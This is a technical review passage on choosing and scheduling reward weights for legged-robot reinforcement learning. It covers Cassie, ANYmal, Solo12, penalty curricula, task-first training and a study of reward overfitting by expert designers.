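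Jumping needed the most changes. The weight on pelvis velocity is 0 while the robot learns to jump in place and 12.5 when it has to reach different targets. The weight on smooth changes of command rises from 0 to 10.

Adding up the weights in each group shows how the emphasis shifts:

| Skill and stage | Imitating the reference | Completing the task | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, stage 1 | 23 | 31.5 | 12 |
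| Walking, stages 2–3 | 23 | 36.5 | 19 |
| Running, stage 1 | 30 | 30.5 | 21 |
| Running, stages 2–3 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Jumping, stage 1 | 30 | 28.5 | 11 |
| Jumping, stages 2–3 | 20.5 | 47.5 | 23 |

The task and smoothness weights rise after stage 1 for every skill. Li and colleagues kept smoothness low at first because it can make a robot too cautious to learn. Two of their other principles match the table less well. They describe imitation as the priority in stage 1, but for walking the task weights add up to more than the imitation weights. They also say smoothness always has the least weight, but it outweighs imitation in the later stages of jumping. These sums are only a rough guide, because the constants α also affect how much each term matters.

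The count of 24 comes from the finished table, so it doesn't show how many runs the tuning took. It also leaves out other numbers set by hand, including the limits at which an attempt ends. Cassie could collect part of the reward by standing, so when learning to run or jump it tended to stay mostly on the ground. To prevent this, Li and colleagues ended an attempt when the feet strayed too far from the reference height.

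### Common faults and the usual changes

Other projects target similar faults with particular reward terms. osrbot's *Design Notes*, for a small biped, include penalties for limping and for standing still when the robot should be moving. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* uses the time feet spend in the air to reward long steps.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Usual change | Source |
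|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | Standing earns part of the reward | End the attempt when the robot strays from the task, or penalize standing under a move command | Li and colleagues; osrbot |
| Shuffling feet | The reward doesn't favour lifting the feet | Reward time in the air | Menlo; LeggedGym-Ex |
| Shaking | Jerky commands cost little in simulation | Penalize the squared change of command, or reward a steady pelvis | NVIDIA; Xie and colleagues |
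| Stomping | Hard landings cost little | Penalize high contact forces, or reward low vertical foot speed | Menlo; Xie and colleagues |
| Asymmetric gait | Uneven steps can also follow the command | Penalize differences between the legs, or add mirrored training data | osrbot; Zhao and colleagues |

The table shows whether to raise or lower a weight, but not by how much. The weight on time in the air is 0.5 for Asimov, 1.5 for osrbot's biped and 0.01 for the small quadrupeds in the previous section. Their forward-speed weights are 1.0, 4.8 and 1.5 respectively, so relative to speed tracking, the air-time weight is about 75 times larger for Asimov than for the quadrupeds.

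Penalties for stomping often have a threshold, so that ordinary steps are not penalized. Menlo penalizes contact forces above about 350 newtons. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) sets the limit at 1,100 newtons for landings, and also penalizes vertical foot speeds above 1.5 m/s near the ground. According to the 2025 version of that paper, uneven gaits are common in humanoids because they have so many joints that many asymmetric gaits can solve the task.

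Changing the reward weights can't fix every fault. Cassie's step lengths were much more uneven on the physical robot than in simulation, and Xie and colleagues did not find the cause. They had already built left-right symmetry into the policy, so a symmetry penalty in simulation would have had little to correct. Menlo reports that reward changes alone did not get Asimov walking on hardware, which also required a more accurate model of the motors, sensor data and timing. NVIDIA similarly advises correcting the simulation instead of compensating with the reward.

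### How teams tune humanoids now

Hand-tuning is still common, and Morgenstein calls it "more of an art than a science". Morgenstein found a favourite set of rewards by trial and error and now reuses it everywhere. In this approach, the policy learns the terms roughly in order of weight, starting with the largest. Morgenstein also prefers terms that designers can adjust separately, so that they can, for example, ask for steps 10 or 15 centimetres high without changing the target speed.

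Another approach is to use fewer weights. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, which makes tuning difficult. It uses a small set of terms so that designers can quickly compare many settings. At 15 minutes per run, they can try 40 settings in the time Zhao and colleagues need for one 10-hour run.

Zhao and colleagues also provide tools for catching mistakes before training. A designer can move the simulated robot by hand and see each term's weight and contribution on screen, so a term with the wrong sign shows up in minutes instead of after a night of training. For every run, the software saves the settings and the exact code, including unfinished edits. It can also scale a group of settings by a single factor, which keeps their ratios fixed and leaves only one number to search.

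They also replace the penalty for falling, which is hard to set because its right size depends on the expected reward from continuing. When an attempt ends, the program adds the critic's estimate of that reward, which makes stopping neutral, and then subtracts 5 if the robot fell. Because the program normalizes rewards first, the same penalty of 5 works for all their tasks. Morgenstein instead adds a bonus for staying alive, which still needs a suitable weight.

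### The case for and against hand-tuning

The best argument for hand-tuning is that people notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Cassie's shaking didn't affect its task in simulation, so a search that ranked policies by task success would not have selected against it. This advantage is greatest when a fault first appears, because once someone has seen it, a program can measure it. Zhao and colleagues now test every policy for jerky motion and joint-limit violations.

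A person can also learn more from each run than a search that uses only the final score. Someone who watches a robot drag its feet knows which terms to look at next. Twenty well-chosen runs of 10 hours each take a little over eight days on one processor, but tuning by hand is still slow when each run takes longer. *AMOR* (2025), which trains simulated and real characters to imitate motions, takes five days to train one policy. Its designers could tune the weights for one dynamic motion in about a day only because their policy accepts new weights without retraining.

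With few runs, it is also easy to mistake luck for improvement. Testing one change with five seeds would take 50 hours at 10 hours per run, so designers have a strong incentive to skip such tests.

The result also depends on where the designer started and what they tried first. *Fingers as Legs* (2026), which trains a robot hand to walk on its fingers, began with rewards for four-legged robots, changed several weights and removed two penalties. The hand moved faster with the new reward than with either of the standard rewards tested. Further experiments left the effect of one term uncertain, but the designers kept it because they had already trained the hardware policies with it.

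Personal taste also affects the outcome. Two designers can watch the same rollout and disagree about whether a gait looks natural or whether a quieter step is worth losing some speed. Morgenstein acknowledges that others may approach reward tuning completely differently. A team can use saved settings to retrace its changes, but it may not know why someone preferred one gait to another unless that person wrote down the reason.

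## Raising penalty weights during training: ANYmal and later robots

A designer can also change the weights while the policy is training. Under a penalty curriculum, the penalty weights start low, so that an untrained robot loses little reward by moving clumsily, and rise to their final values as training proceeds. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) used such a curriculum in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* to train ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot that weighs 32 kilograms.

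### The ANYmal factor

Hwangbo and colleagues report that low penalties on joint torque and speed lead to unnatural motion, and high ones to standing still. They therefore multiplied most of the penalties by a factor k, which starts at 0.3 and changes after every training iteration:

k_next = k^0.997

Because *k* lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power just below 1 makes it slightly larger. After *j* iterations it equals 0.3^(0.997^*j*), which approaches 1 without reaching it.

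| Iterations | k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 184 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.76 |
| 811 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

The terms that define the task keep their full weight throughout training. For walking, these are the two terms for matching the commanded linear and turning velocities. The factor k scales the other six, which cover torque, joint speed, foot clearance, foot slip, body orientation and smoothness. ANYmal also learned to get up after a fall. Body orientation defines that task, so its term keeps its full weight while k scales the other ten. The same factor scales the random disturbances in the simulation.

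The published weights show how much this helps a beginner. Perfect tracking of both velocities earns 4.0 per second, and a robot that stands still under a command of 1 m/s misses 2.3 of that. Suppose that its first attempts at walking raise the torque in all 12 joints from 8 to 11 newton-metres. At full weight, the extra torque costs 3.4 per second, more than the robot could gain by walking. At k = 0.3 it costs only 1.0. (For the invented robot in the first section, k = 0.3 lowers a weight of 0.002 to 0.0006, at which clumsy steps earn more than standing.)

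Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that many other rules would work about as well, provided the factor rises steadily towards 1. They give no figures for training without the curriculum, so its contribution to ANYmal's results is unknown.

### Two days for walking, a week for getting up

The starting value of 0.3 has to be low enough to keep the robot from learning to stand still. Hwangbo and colleagues recommend tuning it by watching the first hundred iterations. If training ends when k reaches about 0.9, it lasts roughly 810 iterations, so the first hundred take about half an hour of the four hours ANYmal needed to learn to walk. The exponent of 0.997 is harder to check early because it should bring k to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training, and the designer has to guess how long training will take.

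They used the same two values for every task and spent most of their effort on other work. They estimated that designing and tuning the reward and starting states for the walking policies takes about two days for a person who understands both the task and reinforcement learning well. At four hours per run, two days allows at most 12 complete runs, one after another. To simplify the search, they fixed the penalty for falling at 1 and tuned the other weights relative to it.

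Developing the policy for recovering from a fall took about a week, with 11 hours of training per run. Getting the simulated robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but the researchers had to revise the reward several times to prevent hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts. The person who trained this policy also had no previous experience with a real robot.

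The recovery policy worked on its first attempt on the physical robot. After this first hardware test, Hwangbo and colleagues relaxed the limits on joint speed, which raised the success rate to 100%.

### Ramps on a fixed timetable

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that their robot, a light, open-source quadruped, could learn to stand still. Their penalty factor rises linearly from 0 to 1, so Solo12 first learns to follow the commanded speed in any way it can, and only later to do so smoothly and efficiently.

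Starting the penalties at zero gives the policy more freedom than ANYmal's 0.3, but nothing discourages violent motion at first. The later penalties then have to correct whatever gait the policy has found.

Unlike the ANYmal team, Aractingi and colleagues compared training with and without the curriculum, using three runs for each. The curriculum gave a higher final reward, better speed tracking and more consistent results. Without it, the policies kept the penalties low but followed the commanded speed poorly. Policies trained on the speed term alone tracked speed well but had high penalties.

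The curriculum runs also had higher rewards early in training, but this is weaker evidence. If the plotted reward includes k, a small k reduces the penalties, so the same behaviour earns a higher reward. The final rewards are easier to compare because k has reached 1 by then.

When Aractingi and colleagues kept the reward curriculum, with its low early penalties, but trained on rough ground from the start, speed tracking was again poor. Their final method introduces rough ground only in the last 1,000 of about 10,000 iterations. A second factor raises the sensor noise and commanded speeds more slowly than the penalties, and they report that this worked better than tying noise and penalties together.

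*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ramp for a Boston Dynamics Spot with an arm on its back. The robot can walk on three legs while using the fourth leg and the arm to handle objects. The weights on the regularization terms, such as those for joint torque and abrupt changes of command, start at zero, rise linearly over the first 10,000 training steps, and then stay constant.

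Zhu and colleagues do not ramp the squared penalty on body-orientation error, which has a weight of −120. They count it as part of the task because the robot has to hold a commanded posture while it works. So they decide whether to scale a term by its purpose, not its sign. They say the ramp speeds up learning, but their ablations removed the gait term and the motor calibration, not the ramp.

### Ramps that depend on performance

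Penalties can depend on the robot's performance instead of a fixed schedule, which raises them whether or not the robot has learned anything. One such rule, used for a Unitree H1 humanoid that copies a person's movements, multiplies every negative reward term by a factor that starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Each update multiplies this factor by 1.0001 if the average attempt lasts more than 120 time steps, and by 0.9999 if it lasts fewer than 40. Otherwise, the factor stays the same.

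The factor changes slowly. Doubling it from 0.5 to 1 takes ln 2 / ln 1.0001, or about 6,900 updates. At 50 time steps per second, the two thresholds correspond to 2.4 and 0.8 seconds. Unlike a fixed timetable, this method lowers the factor again if higher penalties make the robot start falling.

The rule depends on survival, however, and a robot can survive without doing its task. A walking robot that does not have to copy a motion could survive long attempts by standing still. The rule would then raise the penalties, which would make walking even less attractive.

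In *Investigating The Influence Of Curriculum Learning On Quadrupedal Parkour*, Magnus, Arenz and Bohlinger trained a simulated Unitree Go2 to climb boxes and tied the penalties to its success at the task. A single factor β between 0 and 1 scales the penalties, the range of random variation in the simulator and the height of the box, which grows from 2 to 45 centimetres. After an attempt at the current maximum height, β rises by 1/200 if the robot reached all three of its waypoints or covered over 90% of the route without running out of time. If it covered less than 90% and missed a waypoint, β falls by the same amount.

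They compared this with training in which only the box height changed. Scaling the penalties and the random variation as well raised the final value of β by 31%. Part of this gain comes from how it is measured. At β = 0.8, the robot with scaled penalties trains with them at 80% of their full weight, while the comparison robot trains with them at full weight, so the first robot can reach the same β more easily. A fairer comparison would test both policies on the same boxes with the same random variation.

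If a schedule depends on performance and the robot never reaches the top level, the full penalty weights in the published table are higher than any used in training. This also applies to ANYmal, to a lesser degree, if k ends at 0.9.

| Robot | Starting factor | What raises it | Comparison with constant penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal | 0.3 | Every training iteration | None reported |
| Solo12 | 0 | Time, linearly | Higher reward and better speed tracking |
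| Spot with an arm | 0 | Time, linearly over 10,000 steps | None reported |
| H1 humanoid | 0.5 | Attempts longer than 120 steps | None reported |
| Go2 | 0 | Successful climbs | Final level 31% higher, together with scaled random variation |

### Keeping the penalty high and making the task easier

Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, took the opposite approach with simulated characters. They observed that most designers keep the energy penalty low for fear of disrupting learning, so it barely restrains the motion. They kept their own energy penalty high from the start and instead changed how much physical help the character got during training.

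The help comes from two virtual forces on the pelvis. One acts like a spring that keeps the character from falling sideways, and the other pushes it towards the desired forward speed. Both fade until the character moves unaided.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the forces. The first searches for the largest reduction at which the current policy still earns 60% of its original return. The second follows a fixed path towards zero, and each rollout includes several levels of force so that the policy doesn't depend on one of them. On a simple two-legged character, the fixed path needed about half as much data as the search.

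On the fixed path, the help decreases only after the character stays balanced for at least six seconds and its average return reaches 70% of what it earned with full help. The second condition is there because a character could meet the first by standing still or hardly moving. The same condition would address the weakness in the H1 rule.

Without the fading help, the characters fell slowly or stood still. On the simple biped's walking task, Yu and colleagues also tried the usual remedy of cutting the energy weight, from 0.4 to 0.1. The character walked, but jerkily, and its average torque measure was 5.96. With the original weight and the fading help, the torque measure was 2.98, and adding a separate training objective for left-right symmetry lowered it to 2.01. The fairest comparison is between 5.96 and 2.98, since neither policy had the symmetry objective. It suggests that the fading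 help allowed a penalty high enough to halve the torque.

Physical assistance can also lead a character to learn the wrong behavior. In another version, two walls kept the character from falling sideways and gradually moved apart. The character learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell. Replacing the forward push with a moving treadmill did not work even at the easiest level.

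These experiments did not include a gradually rising energy penalty, so they don't show which approach works better. Fading forces are also harder to set up, because the designer must find a form of help that the policy cannot exploit. A penalty factor only requires the designer to separate the terms that define the task from those that can be phased in later.

### Learning the task before the behaviour

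The two-stage method of Freitag and colleagues, whose result on manipulation tasks is in the first section, takes this sorting furthest. The reward is again (1 − w) × task + w × behaviour. The weight w is 0 in the first stage and rises linearly to its target over 200,000 time steps in the second.

The switch happens automatically when the task reward levels off. The program fits a line to the recent, smoothed task reward and switches once the slope stays below 0.001. The task reward is also flat before learning begins, so it must first exceed 1.5 times that of a random policy. Freitag and colleagues used the same settings for all 17 of their simulated tasks.

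SAC and TD3 reuse stored experience, so after the weights change, their stored rewards still reflect the old weights. Freitag and colleagues therefore store the task and behaviour rewards separately and combine them with the current w each time the algorithm samples a stored step. For example, a step with a task reward of 0.6 and a behaviour reward of −0.4 has a combined reward of 0.6 in the first stage and 0.35 once w has reached 0.25. The recorded actions and their outcomes stay valid because they don't depend on the weights. PPO doesn't need this method because it discards old rollouts.

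The next table compares the two-stage method with training on the full reward from the start. Each number is the average of the SAC and TD3 results, with three random seeds per setting.

| Tasks | Target w | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four manipulation tasks (ManiSkill3) | 0.25 | Success | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile-robot navigation | 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | Success | 52.4% | 65.8% |
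| Twelve control tasks (DeepMind Control Suite) | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| The same twelve tasks | 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The mobile robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Its behaviour terms favoured a set driving speed, small accelerations and staying near a planned path. The reward of 10 for reaching the goal stayed outside the mixture, at full weight. When Freitag and colleagues put it inside, it shrank as w rose, and with SAC, pursuing the behaviour terms alone became the better strategy. A formula that lowers the task weight as the behaviour weight rises can undo what the robot learned in the first stage.

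### Where the gains came from

Results for individual tasks vary much more than the averages. On the manipulation tasks, the average gain in the full reward came entirely from one task, in which the robot pulls a cube with a tool. On that task, TD3 rose from −0.02 to 0.23 and SAC from 0.00 to 0.29. The other three tasks averaged 0.378 with either method.

Success must still have risen on at least one of those three tasks, because the average over all four rose by 35.5 percentage points and a single task can add at most 25. Where it rose, the two-stage policies apparently succeeded more often but earned less from the behaviour terms, so the full reward stayed about the same. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the designer cares more about success or about the reward as written.

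Across all 17 tasks and both algorithms, the full reward rose in 21 of 34 comparisons, tied in 3 and fell in 10. The largest fall was from 0.51 to 0.38, with TD3, in a task where a simulated fish swims to a target. The largest rise was from 0.44 to 0.83, with SAC, in a task where a finger spins an object. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

Freitag and colleagues attribute most of the falls to tasks on which the policies earned little task reward. On those tasks, ordinary training could score better by collecting the behaviour reward and ignoring the task. On the mobile robot, TD3 earned slightly more reward without the curriculum because it used smaller accelerations and took longer over each attempt, though it reached the goal no more often.

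### How far the target weight can rise

Freitag and colleagues repeated the manipulation and navigation experiments with target weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On the manipulation tasks, the success rates of ordinary SAC and TD3 fell sharply at 0.25, while those of the two-stage versions stayed close to 100%. At 0.5 the two-stage versions also succeeded less often, but still clearly more often than the ordinary ones. At 0.75, success was near zero with either method.

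Raising w also lowers the task weight, so tripling w from 0.25 to 0.75 increases the ratio of behaviour to task weight ninefold. The ratio is 1/3 at w = 0.25, 1 at 0.5 and 3 at 0.75.

If doing nothing earns the most under the final weights, any penalty curriculum will lead the policy back to inactivity as the penalties reach full strength. This could explain the collapse at 0.75, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The experiment does show that the method tolerates a wider range of weights, but the choice of weights still matters.

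The designer also still has to choose the final weights, because several sets can produce a working policy and a curriculum doesn't determine which trade-off is best. On Solo12, which was trained with a curriculum, raising the weight on power loss from 0 to 3 cut power use from 17.7 to 11.0 watts at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s, but increased the speed error from 0.08 to 0.14 m/s.

### When to switch, and what to keep

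On five of the simulated tasks, Freitag and colleagues compared their automatic switch with two other automatic rules and with fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million time steps. Only the switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and it still beat training on the full reward from the start. The first stage has to last long enough for the policy to learn the task, but beyond that its length made little difference.

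The other two automatic rules used fixed thresholds, one for the task reward and one for the policy's training loss. On the fish-swimming task, training reached neither threshold, so the rules never added the behaviour terms. Freitag and colleagues therefore prefer to wait for a plateau, which requires no estimate of how high the reward should get.

The speed of the change also made little difference. They raised w to 0.5 either at once or over 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 steps, and longer transitions were only slightly better on average.

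Another test, on the finger and tool tasks with only two seeds, examined the effect of carrying the networks and stored experience over from the first stage to the second. Resetting the networks at the switch made training temporarily unstable, and deleting the stored experience made the rewards more variable, but in both cases the final performance was similar to that of the complete method.

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, using an earlier version of the method that switched abruptly to the full reward. That version succeeded mainly because of the networks trained in the first stage, and deleting the stored experience changed little. The newer version's gradual transition may explain the difference, because a restarted network still trains for a while with low behaviour weights and so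 has another chance to learn the task before the penalties become heavy.

Neither experiment tests what happens if the program doesn't recalculate stored rewards, so the practical benefit of recalculating them is still unmeasured. The case for doing so rests on the argument that old rewards describe the wrong objective.

### Outdated value estimates

A common objection to changing the reward weights during training is that the critic, the network that predicts returns, becomes inaccurate even if the robot moves exactly as before. The policy then learns from misleading estimates.

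If each of ANYmal's 12 joints applies 8 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 3.84 per second at full weight. With a discount factor of 0.9988 and 100 time steps per second, the discounted return is equivalent to about 8.3 seconds of reward, so the penalty contributes about −10 at k = 0.3 and −32 at k = 1. Suddenly raising k from 0.3 to 1 would leave the critic's prediction wrong by 22, compared with a return of about 33 for perfect tracking over the same period.

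Under the actual schedule, k never rises by more than about 0.0011 in one iteration, which changes this part of the return by less than 0.04, and the critic can easily adjust to that. Recalculating stored rewards, as Freitag and colleagues do, corrects the data from which SAC and TD3 learn, but the critic still needs time to adjust, which a gradual transition provides.

In their tests, though, an instant switch did almost as well as a gradual one. They suggest that the old and new objectives are similar enough for learning to carry over, because both include the task reward. The objection is sound in principle, but the harm was small on these five tasks. The fading forces of Yu and colleagues have the same problem. Their reward stays fixed, but the same movement has different consequences once the help weakens, so the critic still has to adjust.

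A schedule also changes the scale of the plotted reward during a run, just as a new weight does between runs. In the ANYmal example, the plotted reward falls by 2.7 per second as k rises from 0.3 to 1, even if the robot's behaviour stays the same. Computing the plotted reward with the final weights throughout training avoids this.

### More settings to tune

A schedule is meant to make weights easier to choose, but it adds its own settings. ANYmal's schedule needs a starting value and an exponent. The H1 rule needs a starting value, two thresholds and a rate of change. The two-stage method needs a test for the plateau and a length for the transition. All three also require someone to choose which terms to hold back, and this choice can change from task to task, as it did for body orientation on ANYmal.

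These settings are worth adding if they need less careful tuning than the weights, and there is some evidence that they do. Hwangbo and colleagues used one pair of values for walking, fast running and recovery. Freitag and colleagues used one set for 17 tasks and found that most variations made little difference. But both teams chose the settings themselves and tested them on a limited range of problems.

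Other attempts have had mixed results, according to Freitag and colleagues' review of earlier work. Leyendecker and colleagues (2022) taught a robot delicate assembly tasks by raising the weights on its constraints as it succeeded more often. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) added reward terms in three stages for the driving decisions of autonomous trucks and found the curriculum largely ineffective. The two-stage study found that a curriculum helps most when the policy can learn the task but the behaviour terms discourage the exploration it needs. Before building a schedule, a designer can check whether the policy can learn the task by training once on the task terms alone. If that run fails, lowering the penalties will not be enough.

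## Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm: a study of expert designers

Designers usually judge a set of weights, fixed or scheduled, by how well one learning algorithm performs with it. The same weights may work less well with another algorithm or with different settings of the same one. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data better than new data.

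They first surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the past year, half of them for a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and 15 had started from a reward someone else had written. When performance levelled off too low, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or its settings.

Booth and colleagues define overfitting relative to a learning context, the combination of an algorithm, its hyperparameters and an environment. A reward is overfitted to a context if some other reward scores worse on the task metric in that context but better on average across a wider range of contexts.

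### Ranking thousands of rewards

The test world is a version of Singh and colleagues' grid of food and water, where the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. An episode lasts 200 steps, and after drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each state: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

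Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and removed the rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of expected returns, and varied the discount factor γ and the learning rate (how much each new experience changes the table). They also tested 107 expert-written rewards with four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN. A2C, like PPO, learns from fresh data, while DDQN is a neural-network variant of Q-learning that reuses stored data.

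For each pair of settings, they ranked the rewards by task metric within each setting and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of reward pairs that have the same order in both rankings.

| Settings compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
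| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

In most rows, knowing which of two rewards is better in one setting barely helps predict which is better in the other. The rankings match most closely between PPO and A2C, which learn in similar ways.

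These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each reward had only ten runs per setting, so chance also changes the rankings. Comparing two batches of runs with identical settings would show by how much, but the comparison doesn't include this. The score also sums the metric over all of training, so a reward that leads slowly to a good policy ranks low.

Some differences are too large to be chance. Over 1,000 further runs, agents given the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, but only 10,000 at γ = 0.5. Discounting explains much of this gap. Suppose the food is five steps from the water. At γ = 0.5, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty forever has a discounted return of −0.1. If it drinks and sets off for the food, it receives −0.1 on each step of the way, and the reward for eating is so heavily discounted that its return is about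 −0.16, which is worse than staying thirsty. At γ = 0.99, the trip lowers the return by only 0.25 compared with staying thirsty, and several steps of eating easily make up for that.

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] has the opposite pattern, with about 13,000 at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8. The likely cause here is exploration. If the table of expected returns starts at zero, every untried action looks better than one that has earned −1. An endless run of −1s has a discounted return of −100 at γ = 0.99 but −5 at γ = 0.8, so the agent needs far longer to rule out bad options at the higher γ.

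Booth and colleagues also retested the top-ranked rewards, and in 16 of 18 comparisons the best reward for one setting beat a leading reward from another. The two exceptions suggest that some rewards had originally come first by luck. Both involved the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which had come first at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.8 it outscored the original winner by about 107,000 to 88,000, and at γ = 0.5 it scored slightly higher than the original winner. It lost clearly at the higher learning rate.

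That reward depends only on hunger, so over a fixed 200 steps it ranks policies in the same order as the task metric. The best reward for both PPO and A2C was the metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Neither reward has a separate term for thirst, although Singh and colleagues' learner did best with a small thirst penalty.

### Thirty experts, one hour each

In the second part of the study, 30 people from four US universities designed rewards for the same world. Most were doctoral students, though having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four grid.

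Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All but one of them added something to the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone.

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward a participant had tried, with standard hyperparameters. They counted the final choice as overfitted if, with at least one of the three algorithms, a discarded reward produced over 20,000 more steps without hunger across 5,000 training episodes, an average of more than four per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least when food and water were close together, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward by this measure.

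For example, one participant discarded the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The second reward is close to the first multiplied by 100, so much of the drop in score may come from the overall scale.

The 68% is a generous count because a discarded reward has three chances to beat the submitted one, one per algorithm. The definition of overfitting also requires the submitted reward to be better under the participant's own algorithm settings, but the test leaves those settings out, so someone who picked the worse of two rewards would count as having overfitted. When Booth and colleagues averaged the scores over the three algorithms before comparing, the share fell to 46% (11 of 24).

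### Good steps that add up to a bad policy

Many of the submitted rewards had a more basic fault: even the best policy for the reward did worse on the task metric than the best possible policy. Booth and colleagues tested for this by computing the best policy for each reward directly, without a learning algorithm. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners.

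The main cause was how participants chose the numbers. Most (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match. One of them submitted [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and being only hungry is fairly good, so each number looks sensible by itself. But the algorithm maximizes the sum over time. Suppose that the food is five steps from the water and that thirst always returns ten steps after leaving it. Over 15 steps, the agent can do either of these:

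| Behaviour | Steps without hunger | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water and drink | 0 | 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 |
| Walk to the food, eat for 5 steps, walk back thirsty | 5 | 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 5 × 1 = 1.5 |

Drinking forever earns three times as much as the round trip, but the agent never eats. The fault in this example is that the reward for being only hungry is positive, and any positive value makes staying at the water better. If that reward were −0.1 instead of 0.3, the round trip would total −0.5 and staying would total −1.5.

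Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that the agent would "rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". That participant still gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and this reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Designers of robot rewards can easily make the same mistake. For example, a robot can keep collecting a bonus for staying upright by standing still. This differs from overfitting because a better learning algorithm makes the problem worse, since it maximizes the reward more reliably and so is more likely to produce a robot that doesn't move.

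### What the chosen weights compensate for

Designers keep a set of weights because a particular learner succeeded with it, so the weights partly reflect that learner's limits. For example, the invented robot from the first section loses *w* in reward for each unit of effort. A learner that has to pass through clumsy steps needs *w* between 0.0005 and 0.00075, but one that explores widely enough to find good walking directly could use any *w* from 0.0005 to 0.0045. A designer with the first learner might settle on 0.0006 and publish it as the effort penalty, even though it is that low largely because the learner explores poorly.

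Training length has a similar effect. At *w* = 0.0003, wasteful walking earns slightly more than good walking. The weight looks fine if training happens to stop when the robot has learned the good gait, but with a longer run or a stronger algorithm, the robot moves on to the wasteful one.

The discount factor γ changes the balance between immediate and later reward terms. For example, Sabatini and colleagues gave falling a weight of −200 in their humanoid rewards. At 50 steps a second, a fall one second ahead counts for 61% of that weight at γ = 0.99 and 22% at γ = 0.97, while a torque penalty in the current step counts in full at either value.

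### Rewards tuned for PPO on humanoids

A grid world with four reward values is much simpler than a humanoid. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on a robot model in *FastTD3*, which adapts TD3 to simulators that run many robots at once. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with an existing reward, which they believe others had tuned for PPO, and then with a version they had tuned for FastTD3 by strengthening the penalties.

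| Reward | PPO | FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for PPO | Natural walking | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for a real robot |
| Tuned for FastTD3 | Slow training, walks too slowly | Smooth walking |

Each algorithm did better with its own reward. Seo and colleagues judged the gaits by eye on one robot, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. They don't establish why the arms moved abruptly. Perhaps PPO rarely tried large arm movements, so the designers of its reward never needed a strong penalty against them.

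Some apparent reward problems have other causes. Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, found that SAC learned nothing on a simulated four-legged A1 robot, although PPO learned to walk in minutes. The simulator accepted commands to change a joint's angle by up to 1,432 degrees. PPO starts with small commands and used less than 5% of that range, but SAC spreads its first attempts over all of it. After Raffin cut the range to 3% of its original size, enlarged the network and reduced initial exploration, SAC learned to walk, though it tended to hold one leg in the air.

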